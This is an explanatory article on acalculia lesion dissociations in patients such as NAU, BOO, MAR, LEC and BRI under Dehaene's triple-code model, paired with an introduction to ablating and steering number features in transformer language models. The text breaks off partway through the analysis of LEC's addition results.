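# Acalculia lesion dissociations and the ablation of number features in language models

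## Number skills, brain lesions and model ablation in basic terms

Some people with brain damage can no longer say what 3 × 9 is but still know at once that 7 is larger than 5. Others can still recite the multiplication table but make mistakes when picking the larger of two numbers. Both groups have acalculia, the loss of number or calculation skills through brain damage. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, take such pairs of patients as evidence that the brain handles memorized answers and the sizes of numbers in partly separate ways. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now run comparable experiments on language models. They remove or alter a part of the model that represents numbers and record which number tasks fail.

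According to *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, the neurologist Salomon Henschen coined the term acalculia. Clinicians before him had classed trouble with calculation as part of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Berger later separated primary acalculia, in which the person no longer understands numbers or operations, from secondary acalculia, in which calculation suffers because language, attention, reading or some other ability has failed. Examiners have to distinguish the two because a person who cannot read or say numbers will fail most arithmetic tests even if they still understand arithmetic. Developmental dyscalculia is a separate condition, a difficulty in acquiring number skills, and according to *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* it very rarely comes from brain damage. The same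 paper notes that patients with acalculia often keep some number abilities and lose others, and that no single ranking of these abilities from easy to hard fits every patient.

### Tests of memorized facts and of quantity

An arithmetic fact is a simple sum or product, such as 7 × 8 = 56, that a person recalls from memory without calculating. Researchers usually test these facts with multiplication because schools have children memorize the tables. Nieder (2025) reviews the evidence in *The Calculating Brain* and concludes that adults solve single-digit multiplications almost entirely by retrieval. They answer quickly and, when asked how, usually report that they remembered. Adults also retrieve the answers to roughly 70 to 90% of simple addition problems. A few multiplications are poor tests of retrieval because people can answer them with a rule. Anyone who knows that n × 0 = 0 can answer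 6 × 0 without having memorized it, so careful researchers repeat their analysis without the rule-based problems.

A magnitude judgment is a decision that depends on the size of numbers. The simplest is comparison, choosing the larger of two. Response times suggest that people don't compare numbers by recalling memorized answers. In *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene traces the evidence to a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer, who found that people take longer to compare two digits the closer the digits are in value. For example, people take longer to decide that 9 is larger than 8 than that 9 is larger than 5. The effect extends to two-digit numbers. People who judge whether a number is larger or smaller than 65 respond more slowly to 59 than to 51, although the 5 in the tens place is enough to give the answer in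 both cases. Dehaene infers that people convert the numerals into continuous quantities and compare these much as they would compare two lengths.

The same imprecision appears when people judge sets of dots without counting them. Weber's law describes it: the smallest difference that a person can notice, ΔI, is a constant fraction of the size I, or

ΔI / I = c.

Nieder reports that adults can tell apart sets in a ratio of 9 to 10, while newborns need a ratio of about 4 to 12. Animals show the same dependence on ratio. This is one reason researchers think the sense of quantity is older than number words and does not depend on them.

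Subtraction is used to test a patient's sense of quantity because schools do not usually drill it as a table, so a person solving 9 − 2 may have to work with the quantities themselves. The test is less reliable than its use in the patient literature might suggest, because a patient who has lost the sense of quantity could still answer many easy subtractions from memory. Nieder cites self-reports in which adults used step-by-step procedures on only 30 to 40% of simple subtractions, though on more of the larger ones. Bisection, in which a person names the number midway between two others, is harder to answer from memory, since people do not memorize facts such as 6 being midway between 3 and 9.

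Approximation tasks also test quantity. In *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) gave people an addition problem with two wrong answers and asked which was closer to the correct sum. For 6 + 7, the choices might be 14 and 18. One answer was always off by one, and the other by nearly five on average. People can also solve such a problem by adding exactly and then picking the nearer number, so a low error rate does not by itself show an intact ability to approximate and has to be interpreted alongside response times.

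Research on these tasks repeatedly refers to two structures in the parietal lobe, the upper rear part of each half of the brain. Researchers link the intraparietal sulcus, a groove between the upper and lower parts of each parietal lobe, to the representation of quantity. The angular gyrus is a fold in the lower part, near the border with the temporal lobe. Researchers have long associated the left angular gyrus with verbal memory and arithmetic facts, though recent recordings and stimulation studies have cast doubt on its role.

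### The triple-code model

The most influential account of how these abilities fit together is the triple-code model, which Dehaene proposed in 1992 and developed with the neurologist Laurent Cohen. In this model, the brain represents numbers in three forms. A digit code, in visual areas on the underside of both hemispheres, represents a number as a string of numerals. A verbal code, in the language areas of the left hemisphere, represents it as a sequence of words, which people use to retrieve facts such as "nine times nine, eighty-one". A quantity code, in the lower parietal areas of both hemispheres, represents it as a position on a number line. A person can solve a simple problem by two routes. On the direct route, they turn 3 × 3 into words and recall the rest of the phrase from memory. On the indirect route, they turn the digits into quantities, work on those, and then name the result.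 Damage to the direct route should remove arithmetic facts and spare comparison, bisection and most subtraction. Damage to the quantity code should impair those three abilities but spare the facts, so that a person can still say that 3 × 3 is 9 but makes mistakes about which number is larger.

The model also predicts which losses should occur together, which makes it easier to prove wrong. Lemer and colleagues set out these predictions before testing their patients. A person who has lost multiplication through a verbal deficit should be slow or inaccurate at counting, because counting uses number words, but should still be able to approximate well and to subitize (name the number of one to three objects at a glance). A person who has lost subtraction through a quantity deficit should have trouble with approximation, subitizing and comparing sets of dots, even though dots involve no numerals.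 The main rival view is that the brain keeps a separate memory store for each operation and that a lesion may hit any of them. On that view, there is no particular reason to expect a patient with poor subtraction to be poor at judging dots.

Patients with a damaged link between the two hemispheres provide a first test of the model. The model places the verbal code only in the left hemisphere, so these patients' right hemisphere should recognize digits and the quantities they represent but have no access to number words or the facts stored in them. Dehaene describes a patient with damage to the rear half of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the hemispheres. When examiners flashed the digits 5 and 6 on the left side of the patient's view, so that they reached the right hemisphere first, the patient could decide that 5 was smaller than 6 but could not read the digits aloud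 or add them.

Cohen and Dehaene found a related pattern in GOD and SMA, two patients with pure alexia, a loss of reading after damage to visual areas in the left hemisphere. Both patients looked at 44 pairs of two-digit numerals and pointed to the larger number without error. When they read the same pairs aloud, they made errors on 89% and 91% of them. Shown 78 and 76, one patient read "seventy eight, seventy nine" while correctly pointing to 78. Both also made calculation errors, mostly because they misread the problems. A patient might read 2 × 3 as "two times five" and answer "ten", the correct product of the numbers spoken. When the examiners read the problems to them, both patients calculated perfectly. In Berger's terms, this was a secondary acalculia. The result supports the idea that digits can reach the quantity code without passing through words. It also shows how easily an examiner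 could mistake a reading problem for a loss of arithmetic facts.

### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage impairs task A but spares task B. A double dissociation adds a second case in which damage impairs B but spares A. The scores in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Invented scores, % correct | Multiplication facts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 22 | 96 |
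| Patient 2 | 94 | 70 |

Patient 1 alone gives a single dissociation, which might mean only that multiplication is harder and so any damage would show there first. Patient 2 makes that explanation much less likely, although philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much more the pair can prove. Patient 2's score of 70% on comparisons is poor, because someone who guesses gets half of all comparisons right, though hardly any multiplications. The dissociation is double because Patient 1 did better on comparison than on multiplication and Patient 2 did the reverse. Lemer and colleagues stress that the patients need not be equally impaired overall.

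Researchers also need a rule for what counts as impaired. Lemer and colleagues compared their patients with 31 healthy people and expressed each result as a z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the patient's score, μ the average of the healthy group and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the healthy scores spread. If healthy people averaged 97% on comparison with a standard deviation of 3 points, Patient 2 would have a z-score of −9, far outside the normal range. The same formula works for the difference between two tasks. This is useful because a brain-damaged person is often slow at everything, and a dissociation requires a gap between the tasks that is larger than the gap in healthy people.

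### Transformers and the operations that alter them

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or numerals. Some models treat 56 as one token, and others split it into 5 and 6. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

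Each layer does two kinds of work. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, usually earlier ones, so that the position after "3 × 9 =" can receive information about the 3 and the 9. Its feed-forward part, which researchers call the MLP, works on each position separately. An MLP neuron is one unit in that part: it responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the strength of the response. If h is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, a the combined output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP, then the layer produces

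h_next = h + a + m.

Each layer adds its output to the vector, which makes the vector a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A number feature is a direction, a neuron or a periodic component of a model's internal activity that carries information about a number. Suppose d is a vector of length 1 that gives a direction in the residual stream. The dot product h·d measures how far a residual-stream vector h extends along d. If h·d tends to be high for large numbers and low for small ones, d is a candidate magnitude signal. Researchers then intervene on the model to test whether it uses d, because being able to read magnitude from d does not show that it does.

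Ablation removes a component's contribution. To delete the direction d, the researcher replaces h with

h' = h − (h·d)d.

The new vector h' has no component along d, since h'·d = 0, and its components at right angles to d are unchanged. In two dimensions, for example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then h·d = 3 and h' = (0, 4). A later layer may add the information back to the residual stream, so researchers often repeat the deletion at several layers.

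Steering adds a chosen vector to the activity in order to change the model's behavior:

h' = h + αd,

where the number α sets the strength and the sign of the push. With α = 2 the vector (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). The two operations have different effects on a comparison. Deleting d gives every number the same value along that direction, so that 7 and 5 no longer differ there. If the researcher steers both numbers by the same amount, both values shift and the difference between them survives, at least at the point of the intervention.

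Zero ablation sets the output of a component, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron, to zero. Mean ablation replaces that output with its average over many inputs, which removes what was specific to the current input while keeping the activity at a typical level. Activation patching replaces the activity at one place in the model with the activity from the same place in a run on a different input, to test how much the output shifts toward the output of that other run. A researcher might run the model on "3 × 9 =" and insert activity from a run on "3 × 8 =". If the answer changes from 27 to 24, the patched component carried information that the answer depended on. Researchers repeat such tests across the model to try to identify a circuit, the subset of components and connections responsible for a task.

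The same definitions of dissociation apply to language models, except that two ablations of the same model replace the two patients, and the intact model's scores replace those of the healthy group. A single dissociation occurs when one ablation lowers accuracy on multiplication facts such as 3 × 9 but leaves comparison intact. A double dissociation also requires a second ablation, of a different component, that impairs comparison but spares the multiplication facts.

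## Lost arithmetic facts and lost quantity knowledge in patients DRC, NAU, BOO and MAR

In 1982 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a patient who could no longer readily recall the answers to simple sums. He had to work out a problem such as 8 + 4, for example by counting. He did badly on timed tests but well on untimed ones, and he still had a sense of how large an answer should be. The case suggested that a person can understand addition, and know roughly what a sum comes to, without remembering the exact answer. It also showed that accuracy scores alone can hide such a loss, because a patient with enough time can count instead.

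Warrington drew her conclusions from one patient. Neuropsychologists often study single patients because lesions differ in size and place, and averaging over patients makes sense only if they have all lost the same ability. The value of a single case depends on its details, especially what else the patient could and could not do.

### NAU's approximate arithmetic

In 1991, Dehaene and Cohen reported a far more severe loss in a patient called NAU. He was in his early forties and had been a successful salesman, according to Discover's *A Head for Numbers*. In *The Number Sense* (1997), Dehaene writes that NAU had a bad fall at home, perhaps because of sudden bleeding in the brain, and was left with a very large lesion in the back half of his left hemisphere. Three years later he spoke with effort and could not read any words. He could name a digit only by counting up to it. When he saw a 5,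 he counted on his fingers from one and stopped at five, so he must have recognized the digit before he could say its name.

NAU could no longer add exactly. When Dehaene asked him for 2 + 2, he answered 3, and at other times 4 or 5, but never a number as far off as 9. He accepted 5 + 7 = 11 more than half the time but consistently rejected 5 + 7 = 19. He tolerated larger errors when the numbers were larger. For example, he rejected 4 + 5 = 3 but accepted 14 + 15 = 23, although both answers are too low by 6. That error is two thirds of the correct sum in the small problem and about a fifth in the large one, so these judgments fit Weber's law.

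NAU's general knowledge was vague in the same way. He thought that a year had about 350 days, that an hour had about fifty minutes and that a dozen eggs was "six or ten eggs". He quickly pointed to 8 as larger than 7, and he could sort two-digit numbers into those above and below 55, with errors only for close numbers such as 53. On a vertical scale from 1 to 100, he placed numbers in roughly the right region, though he put 10 a quarter of the way up and 75 much too near the top. He could not tell odd numbers from even ones, a distinction that approximate size does not help to make.

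NAU's multiplication judgments do not fit a simple split between lost facts and preserved quantities. NAU judged multiplications more or less at random and even accepted 3 × 3 = 96, which someone with a working sense of quantity should be able to see is far too large. A supporter of the triple-code model could reply that people learn products as phrases and almost never practice estimating them. This is plausible, but it means that NAU's preserved sense of quantity covered comparison and addition, not all of arithmetic.

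There are also two general reasons for caution. DRC and NAU both lost exact answers and kept approximate ones, but exact answers may be harder to produce than approximate ones. NAU's lesion was also so large that his remaining abilities may have come from his undamaged right hemisphere. Dehaene makes this point himself and cites J. S., an American soldier who lost most of his left hemisphere in Vietnam. J. S. can recognize and compare numerals and estimate the number of objects in a set, but he solves only about half of single-digit additions and subtractions and fails at multiplication.

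Dehaene and Cohen tested whether the right hemisphere can approximate a sum. They flashed additions to the right hemisphere of a patient whose hemispheres were partly disconnected and asked her whether the answers were correct. She accepted even answers as far off as 2 + 2 = 9 about half of the time, as if she were guessing. But in one series she judged 15 of 16 problems correctly, and Dehaene concludes that her right hemisphere could estimate. He puts the probability of such a run by chance at less than 1 in 4,000, which matches the probability of exactly 15 correct guesses in 16 (16/2¹⁶, or 1 in 4,096). That probability applies to a series chosen in advance, but Dehaene singled this one out because it was unusual. The more series the patient completed, the more likely one of them would look impressive by luck, so the evidence that NAU's estimates came from the right hemisphere is weak.

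### BOO and the loss of rote verbal knowledge

*Cerebral pathways for calculation* (Dehaene and Cohen, *Cortex*, 1997) describes two patients with contrasting deficits. MAR had a good memory for arithmetic facts but a poor understanding of quantity, while BOO had lost arithmetic facts. Both could read Arabic numerals aloud and write them to dictation.

Trouble with saying or writing numbers, like the misreading in GOD and SMA, can look like a loss of arithmetic facts. Dehaene describes a patient, H. Y., who would say that two times five is thirteen while correctly writing 2 × 5 = 10. Another patient responded to 4 + 5 by saying "eight" and writing 5, but then pointed to 9 when given a choice of digits. Both had retrieved the right answer but made errors when saying or writing it. Since BOO and MAR could read and write numbers, such errors cannot explain most of their trouble with arithmetic.

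BOO, a recently retired schoolteacher, had a stroke that damaged her left lenticular nucleus, part of the basal ganglia (clusters of nerve cells below the cortex). She made mistakes on multiplications as easy as 2 × 3 and 4 × 4. Yet she could compare two numbers, say which number fell between two others, and solve subtractions such as 8 − 3. She could also work out 2 × 3 by mentally counting three groups of two objects, which shows that she understood what multiplication means and lacked only the memorized result.

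BOO's difficulties extended well beyond arithmetic. She could not recite the alphabet past D, and she failed to count by twos ("two four six eight ten"). She stumbled over *Au clair de la lune*, a nursery rhyme that nearly every French person knows. Although she was a devout Christian, she mixed up the words of several prayers and once ended the Our Father with "and do not forgive but may thy kingdom come". She had presumably recited much of this material all her life, so she had probably learned it properly.

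BOO's failures with the alphabet and prayers are the main reason to describe her problem as one of verbal memory. Both are long strings of words, unrelated to quantity, in which each part prompts the next. In the triple-code model, a child learns "three times nine, twenty-seven" in the same way. Damage to number knowledge would not explain why she lost the prayers. A loss of rote word sequences explains why she lost both the prayers and the arithmetic facts, and it predicts that she should still understand which number is larger.

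A patient can lose two abilities together even if they depend on different mechanisms, because a stroke can damage neighboring circuits. Dehaene accepts that multiplication tables, prayers and nursery rhymes may not be stored in exactly the same circuits. NAU could recite "2, 4, 6, 8", which BOO could not, but he failed at 2 + 2 and accepted absurd products. Being able to recite a number series therefore does not guarantee access to arithmetic facts, though NAU's severe language problems make him hard to compare with BOO.

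Other patients support the link between arithmetic facts and verbal memory. *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe* (Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues, 2000) describes ATH, a 55-year-old woman with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke. She could not recite the alphabet past F without errors, and she did much worse on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. Margarete Hittmair-Delazer described a patient with a left subcortical lesion who had lost his addition and multiplication tables but, like BOO, knew enough about arithmetic to work out a fact he could not remember. He could still calculate 7 × 8 as 7 × 10 − 7 × 2.

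### Gerstmann's syndrome

MAR's problems with numbers were part of Gerstmann's syndrome, which combines acalculia with trouble writing (agraphia), difficulty telling the fingers apart (finger agnosia) and confusion between left and right. According to EyeWiki's *Gerstmann Syndrome*, the neurologist Joseph Gerstmann first described it in 1924 in a 52-year-old woman after a stroke on the left side. The damage is typically in the parietal lobe of the language-dominant hemisphere, usually the left in right-handed people, and many studies link the syndrome to the angular gyrus.

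A diagnosis of Gerstmann's syndrome gives little information about what kind of acalculia a person has. StatPearls, an online medical reference, suggests that doctors ask the patient to copy and solve 85 − 27 and then do a multiplication mentally. These problems can reveal trouble with calculation, but a patient might fail 85 − 27 because they have a poor sense of quantity or because they have forgotten how to borrow from the tens. Distinguishing the possible causes requires tests of comparison and bisection and a range of single-digit problems.

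Researchers also disagree about why the four difficulties occur together. *Gerstmann's Syndrome and Limb Apraxia* reports a patient who had all four at two and four months after a left-hemisphere lesion, with no other relevant deficit except limb apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out skilled movements. But acalculia and difficulty telling one's fingers apart can each occur without the other. Relias Media's *Functional Neuroanatomy of Gerstmann Syndrome* summarizes an experiment in which researchers scanned five healthy young adults as they calculated, wrote, identified fingers and judged left and right. They found no part of the parietal cortex that all four tasks activated, but the areas involved had connections to one small region of white matter, the nerve fibers beneath the cortex. A single lesion there might disturb four separate functions by cutting their connections. With only five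 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a shared area of cortex.

Dehaene prefers a deeper link, though he calls it highly speculative. He suggests that the lower parietal cortex represents the order of the fingers, the layout of space and the number line on similar principles. When he asked MAR to move his middle finger, MAR moved his index finger, and Dehaene compares this with MAR's inability to place 2 and 3 on the number line. The case that MAR lost quantity knowledge rests on the number tasks, not on this idea.

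### MAR's performance on number tasks

MAR was a strongly left-handed 68-year-old retired artist. A stroke had damaged his right inferior parietal cortex, the lower part of the parietal lobe. He spoke fluently and read words and numbers perfectly. His writing was poor at first but soon recovered.

The table shows MAR's results beside BOO's. Dehaene's accounts of the two patients, including *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Numeracy* (2001), give percentages for MAR's main difficulties and describe most of the other results in words.

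| Task | BOO | MAR |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Errors even on 2 × 3 and 4 × 4 | Knew most of the table |
| Subtraction | Relatively preserved | 75% errors |
| Addition | Simple sums preserved | More than half of single-digit sums correct |
| Comparison | Relatively preserved | 16% errors |
| Choosing which of two numbers is closer to a third | Preserved | About 20% errors |
| Bisection | Relatively preserved | 77 or 78% errors, depending on the account |

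MAR could say "three times nine is twenty-seven" without hesitation. He added well when memory sufficed, but failed when the total went above ten. He could not solve 8 + 5 by splitting it into 8 + 2 and 3, as most adults can. In subtraction, he answered 2 for 2 − 1 and 7 for 9 − 8. When he failed at 3 − 1, he explained that he no longer knew what the operation meant. The examiners read the problems aloud while showing them to him, so he is unlikely to have misread them. He also failed when he could choose the answer from a list, so his trouble is unlikely to have been only in expressing it.

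Some of MAR's errors suggest that he had confused the operations. He answered 9 to 6 − 3 and at one point 4 to 3 − 1, the correct answers to 6 + 3 and 3 + 1. After writing the 9, he remarked that he was adding when he should be subtracting. Asked to divide 4 by 2, he replied that four times three is twelve. A person who has lost the sense of quantity might well fall back on whatever memorized fact the digits bring to mind, but a person who has lost only the procedure for subtraction might do the same. The subtraction score alone therefore cannot show that he had lost his understanding of quantity.

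Bisection is better evidence because it involves no arithmetic sign that a patient could confuse. Asked for the number midway between 3 and 5, MAR answered 3 and then 2. For 10 and 20, he answered 30, then changed it to 25 and apologized that he did not visualize numbers very well. According to Dehaene, he also placed 3 in the middle of 4 and 8. Answers outside the interval show more than imprecision. NAU, who thought in approximations, would probably not make this mistake.

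MAR had little trouble with the same task when it used other material. He knew which letter falls between B and D, which day between Tuesday and Thursday, and which month between February and April. He could also find the middle of two musical notes. He therefore understood what "between" means and could search an ordered series. These questions were probably easier than many of the number questions, since each of the examples skips only one item, while 10 and 20 are ten apart. But he also failed with 3 and 5, which skip only one number. Oddly, he did not recite "three, four, five" to find the answer, although he could presumably recite the days of the week. Perhaps he tried to judge quantity when given numbers, even when the word sequence would have been enough.

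### How much of the comparison ability survived

MAR chose the larger number in 84% of trials, but since half of all guesses are right, he knew the answer less often than that. Suppose that MAR knew the answer in a proportion p of trials and guessed in the rest. His error rate would then be

(1 − p) / 2 = 0.16,

which gives p = 0.68. On this simple model he knew the larger number in about two thirds of the trials and guessed in the other third. In bisection there are many possible wrong answers and guessing helps much less, so the gap between 16% and 77% exaggerates how much better he was at comparison. The gap remains wide after this correction.

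An error rate of 16% is nevertheless high for such an easy task. The alexic patients GOD and SMA made no errors on it. ATH made only 2 errors in 288 trials across three comparison tests. Cohen and colleagues note that even patients with the largest left-hemisphere lesions can generally still compare numerals. When ATH judged which of two numbers was closer to a third, she made 1 error in 30, whereas MAR was wrong about one time in five. The stimuli were not identical, but MAR clearly had a problem with magnitude that these other patients did not.

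It is less clear that MAR had lost the quantity representation altogether. If his sense of quantity had only become blurred, he would still know that 9 is larger than 2 but make errors on neighboring numbers. The comparison error that Dehaene quotes, in which MAR insisted that 5 was larger than 6, is consistent with this explanation. Bisection and subtraction require a more exact result than comparison, so a blurred representation could also explain why he did worse on them, but it cannot easily explain why he put 30 between 10 and 20.

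MAR also did well with quantities in concrete settings. He could estimate the length of Columbus's voyage, the distance from Marseille to Paris and the size of the crowd at a big football match. After failing to divide 4 by 2, he immediately shared four marbles between two imaginary children. He could say how much time passes between 9 and 11 in the morning, but could not do the equivalent subtraction. He also converted 8 p.m. into "20 o'clock", as the French often call it, but failed at 8 + 12. The conversion might come from memory, since there are only twelve afternoon hours to learn, but his success with the marbles and the distances is harder to explain that way.

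Dehaene concludes that MAR no longer understood numbers as abstract magnitudes but could still reason about amounts when he had something concrete to picture, so he had not lost all knowledge of quantity. MAR also still knew many facts associated with numbers. The number 5 reminded him of the five pillars of Islam, and he could lecture on the events of 1789. Such knowledge seems not to depend on being able to say whether 5 is larger than 6.

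### The two routes and the rival explanation

Dehaene and Cohen took BOO and MAR as evidence for the two routes of the triple-code model. In their account, the direct, verbal route runs from the language areas through the basal ganglia and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and back to the cortex. Loops of this kind help people reproduce automatic sequences of movements, and Dehaene and Cohen suggest that one of them completes "two times five" with "ten". They attributed BOO's acalculia to damage to this route and MAR's to damage to the indirect route, which depends on the quantity code in the inferior parietal cortex. Dehaene argues that patients like MAR no longer understand quantities and that poor calculation is only one consequence.

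Michael McCloskey and his colleagues proposed the rival view, in which a lesion can remove any one operation. As Cohen and colleagues summarize it, people convert every arithmetic problem into a single abstract representation of what the numbers mean, then use a separate process for each operation. On this view, BOO would have lost the process for multiplication and MAR the process for subtraction.

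This explains the two patients' calculation scores well enough, but it explains less about their other symptoms. McCloskey's account does not predict that a patient with poor multiplication should forget her prayers, or that a patient with poor subtraction should fail to find the middle of 3 and 5. MAR is also difficult to explain. If multiplication depends on the abstract meaning of numbers, damage to that meaning should disrupt multiplication too, yet he still knew most of the multiplication table. The strength of this objection depends on how much of that meaning he had lost. A defender of McCloskey could argue from the 84% of comparisons MAR got right that he retained enough of it to look up a product.

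People can add by memory or by working with quantities, so the triple-code model also predicts that a patient's addition should never be much worse than both multiplication and subtraction, and should never survive when both are lost. MAR fits this prediction because he did better at addition than at subtraction but could not go beyond the sums he remembered. According to Cohen and colleagues, other published patients with dissociations between operations had shown the same intermediate performance on addition. McCloskey's account would allow many other combinations, so this pattern supports the triple-code model, though the evidence comes from a small number of patients.

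### The hemisphere problem and partial sparing

The pair is weakest as evidence about where quantity knowledge is located in the brain. BOO's lesion was on the left and MAR's on the right, so their damage differed in side as well as in depth and location. Dehaene and Cohen believe that MAR belonged to a minority of people whose brains mirror the usual layout, with language on the right. His strong left-handedness makes this more likely, and his Gerstmann's syndrome suggests damage to the dominant hemisphere, but neither proves it. Most left-handed people also rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, and acalculia can follow right-sided damage even in right-handed people. *New onset isolated acalculia as a consequence of right temporo-parieto-occipital junction infarct* describes one such patient, a right-handed man aged 74.

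Some later summaries omit that MAR's lesion was on the right. Dehaene's *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, for example, presents him as confirmation of what the model predicts for lesions of the left inferior parietal area. It also reports several other patients with damage in the dominant hemisphere and Gerstmann's syndrome, all of whom had severe trouble with subtraction and bisection. If these reports are accurate, the pattern does not depend on MAR's unusual brain.

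Even if MAR did have a mirror-image brain, his undamaged left parietal lobe should have been able to compare numbers, because the triple-code model places quantity codes in both hemispheres. This may be why he still got most comparisons right. It does not explain why he got as many wrong as he did, unless the damaged side interfered with the healthy one or the healthy side was less precise. Dehaene reports that the right hemisphere of split-brain patients is only slightly slower and less accurate at comparison than the left.

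Neither BOO nor MAR shows a complete loss of one ability with the other completely intact. Dehaene calls BOO's knowledge of quantities "fully preserved" in one account and only "relatively preserved" in another. Cohen and colleagues write that MAR's multiplication facts were "better preserved" than his subtraction, which is a weaker claim than saying they were normal. The contrast between the patients is large enough to make task difficulty an unlikely explanation, but both patients may have had some damage to both abilities, in different proportions. Tests with sets of dots examine a patient's sense of quantity more directly, and researchers later used them with LEC and BRI.

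## Approximate and exact number knowledge in patients LEC and BRI

Lemer and colleagues studied approximation in depth in two new patients, giving both patients and the healthy controls the same set of tasks. Dehaene and Cohen had not studied it in depth in BOO and MAR.

LEC was a 76-year-old retired midwife. Bleeding in her left parietal lobe, around the intraparietal sulcus, had caused acalculia and the other symptoms of Gerstmann's syndrome. She also showed signs of simultagnosia, difficulty seeing several objects at once or fitting the parts of a scene together. When she described a complex picture, she named separate details without connecting them.

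BRI was a 45-year-old former secretary whose frontal and temporal lobes had shrunk, mainly on the left. She had aphasia and features of semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose knowledge of what words and objects mean. She could match two pictures of houses but had trouble pairing a hammer with a nail. She read 33 numerals aloud correctly, so misreading cannot explain her arithmetic errors.

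### The predictions

Lemer and colleagues derived three predictions from the triple-code model, which separates a verbal system from a quantity system. BRI's damage mainly affected language, so she should do worse at multiplication, while LEC's parietal damage should make her worse at subtraction.

They also expected BRI to be better at approximate addition than at exact addition, and LEC to show the reverse pattern. The quantity system is too imprecise to tell 13 from 14 reliably, so an exact sum of that size requires words, while a rough estimate does not.

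The last prediction extended the contrast to dots. If one quantity system represents both the numeral 40 and a cloud of 40 dots, damage to it should impair judgments of both. LEC should therefore fail with dots as well as numerals, while BRI should do well with both except when she has to count. This prediction is the most informative of the three because it does not follow from the rival view that each operation has a separate memory store.

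### Results on the whole battery

The table gives error rates and, where available, response times for correct answers. Healthy people took about one second on average to solve the single-digit problems in the first four rows.

| Task | Controls | BRI | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 4.3% errors | 77.8%, 4.9 s | 5.6%, 2.5 s |
| Subtraction | 2.2% | 16.7%, 3.7 s | 18.5%, 4.2 s |
| Addition | 1.9% | 9.3%, 3.3 s | 0%, 3.0 s |
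| Division | 2.8% | 94.4% | 33.3%, 4.2 s |
| Choosing the exact sum | 3.9% | 32.5% on large problems | 4.4% over this task and the next |
| Choosing the nearer estimate | 3.2% | 5% on large problems, 15% on small | 1.4 s slower than for exact sums |
| Naming 1 to 8 squares | 2.1%, 1.2 s | 7.5%, 2.5 s | 2.5%, 3.1 s |
| Extra time per square, 1 to 3 squares | 24 ms | 77 ms | 540 ms |
| Extra time per square, larger sets | 291 ms | 1,196 ms | 838 ms |
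| Comparing two-digit numerals | Fewer errors than with dots | Errors in normal range | Severely impaired |
| Comparing clouds of dots | More errors than with numerals | Errors in normal range | Near chance |

### Multiplication and subtraction

The patients saw each problem on a screen and said the answer aloud. The multiplication, subtraction and addition problems covered every pair of digits from 0 to 9 except 0 and 0, for a total of 54 problems per operation. A voice-activated switch recorded the response times.

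BRI got 42 of the 54 multiplications wrong, and in about 60% of her errors she gave the sum instead of the product. She said "nine" for 4 × 5 and "four" for 0 × 4. As with MAR's confusion of plus and minus, she may have lost track of which operation to perform. But even excluding the problems on which she gave the sum, she failed well over half of the rest. The size of the answers does not explain her multiplication errors either, because she made only 4 errors on 54 subtractions with the same results, such as 80 − 8 to match a product of 72.

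LEC's contrast is smaller. She made 3 errors in multiplication and 10 in subtraction, a difference that Lemer and colleagues report as significant (p < 0.05). With Yates's correction for small counts, the difference just misses the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.08). Her response times are stronger evidence. She took 1.7 seconds longer to subtract than to multiply, while healthy people were slightly faster at subtraction. Her number of errors was also within the control group's normal range for multiplication (z = 0.25) but above it for subtraction (z = 4.9).

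The two patients were almost equally bad at subtraction. BRI made 9 errors and LEC 10, and both took about four seconds. Each patient had the predicted gap between subtraction and multiplication, but BRI's subtraction was "preserved" only in comparison with her multiplication. Compared with healthy people, she had a clear deficit in both (z = 4.3 for subtraction).

The original predictions did not cover division. BRI solved one of 18 problems, and nearly all her answers were larger than either number in the problem, as if she no longer knew what dividing meant. LEC got a third of the problems wrong. Lemer and colleagues suggest that division may require both systems, since a person solving 12 ÷ 3 has to search the multiplication table and needs a rough estimate to know where to start.

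### Exact and approximate addition

In the next task, the patients saw an addition problem with two possible answers below it and, with no time limit, pressed a key on the side of the answer they chose. In the exact version, one answer was correct and the other was off by one or two. In 90% of these problems, both answers were odd or both were even, so the patients could not find the wrong one by working out whether the sum should be odd or even. In the approximate version, both answers were wrong and the patients chose the nearer one. Small problems used numbers from 1 to 5, and large problems used numbers from 5 to 9.

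BRI chose the wrong answer on 32.5% of the large exact problems but 5% of the large approximate ones. Under the simple guessing model used for MAR's comparisons, these error rates imply that she knew about 35% of the exact answers and 90% of the approximate ones. Healthy people also found large numbers harder in the exact version, but the increase in difficulty was much greater for BRI.

BRI got 15% of the small approximate problems wrong, so the paper's summary is too strong in describing her approximation as intact. Relative to the controls, this deficit (z = 2.52) was slightly larger than her deficit on the large exact problems (z = 2.17). Lemer and colleagues propose that people automatically recall the exact sum when the numbers are small, so a wrong sum from BRI's damaged memory may have misled her. Brain scans of healthy people give this explanation some support, but it was not among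 the original predictions.

LEC's error rates were normal in both versions. Only her response times and her comments about the task fit the prediction. She at first refused to do the approximate version because she felt unable to. When she agreed, she said she worked out the exact sum and then compared it with the two answers. This would explain why she took 1.4 seconds longer to estimate than to choose an exact sum, a far larger difference than in the healthy group (z = 23.58).

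After computing that 6 + 7 is 13, she still had to decide whether 14 or 18 was closer, and she usually got this right. Perhaps she used the counting sequence, in which 14 comes immediately after 13. An answer that is off by one is always next to the correct sum in that sequence, so she could have chosen it without any sense of how far away 18 was.

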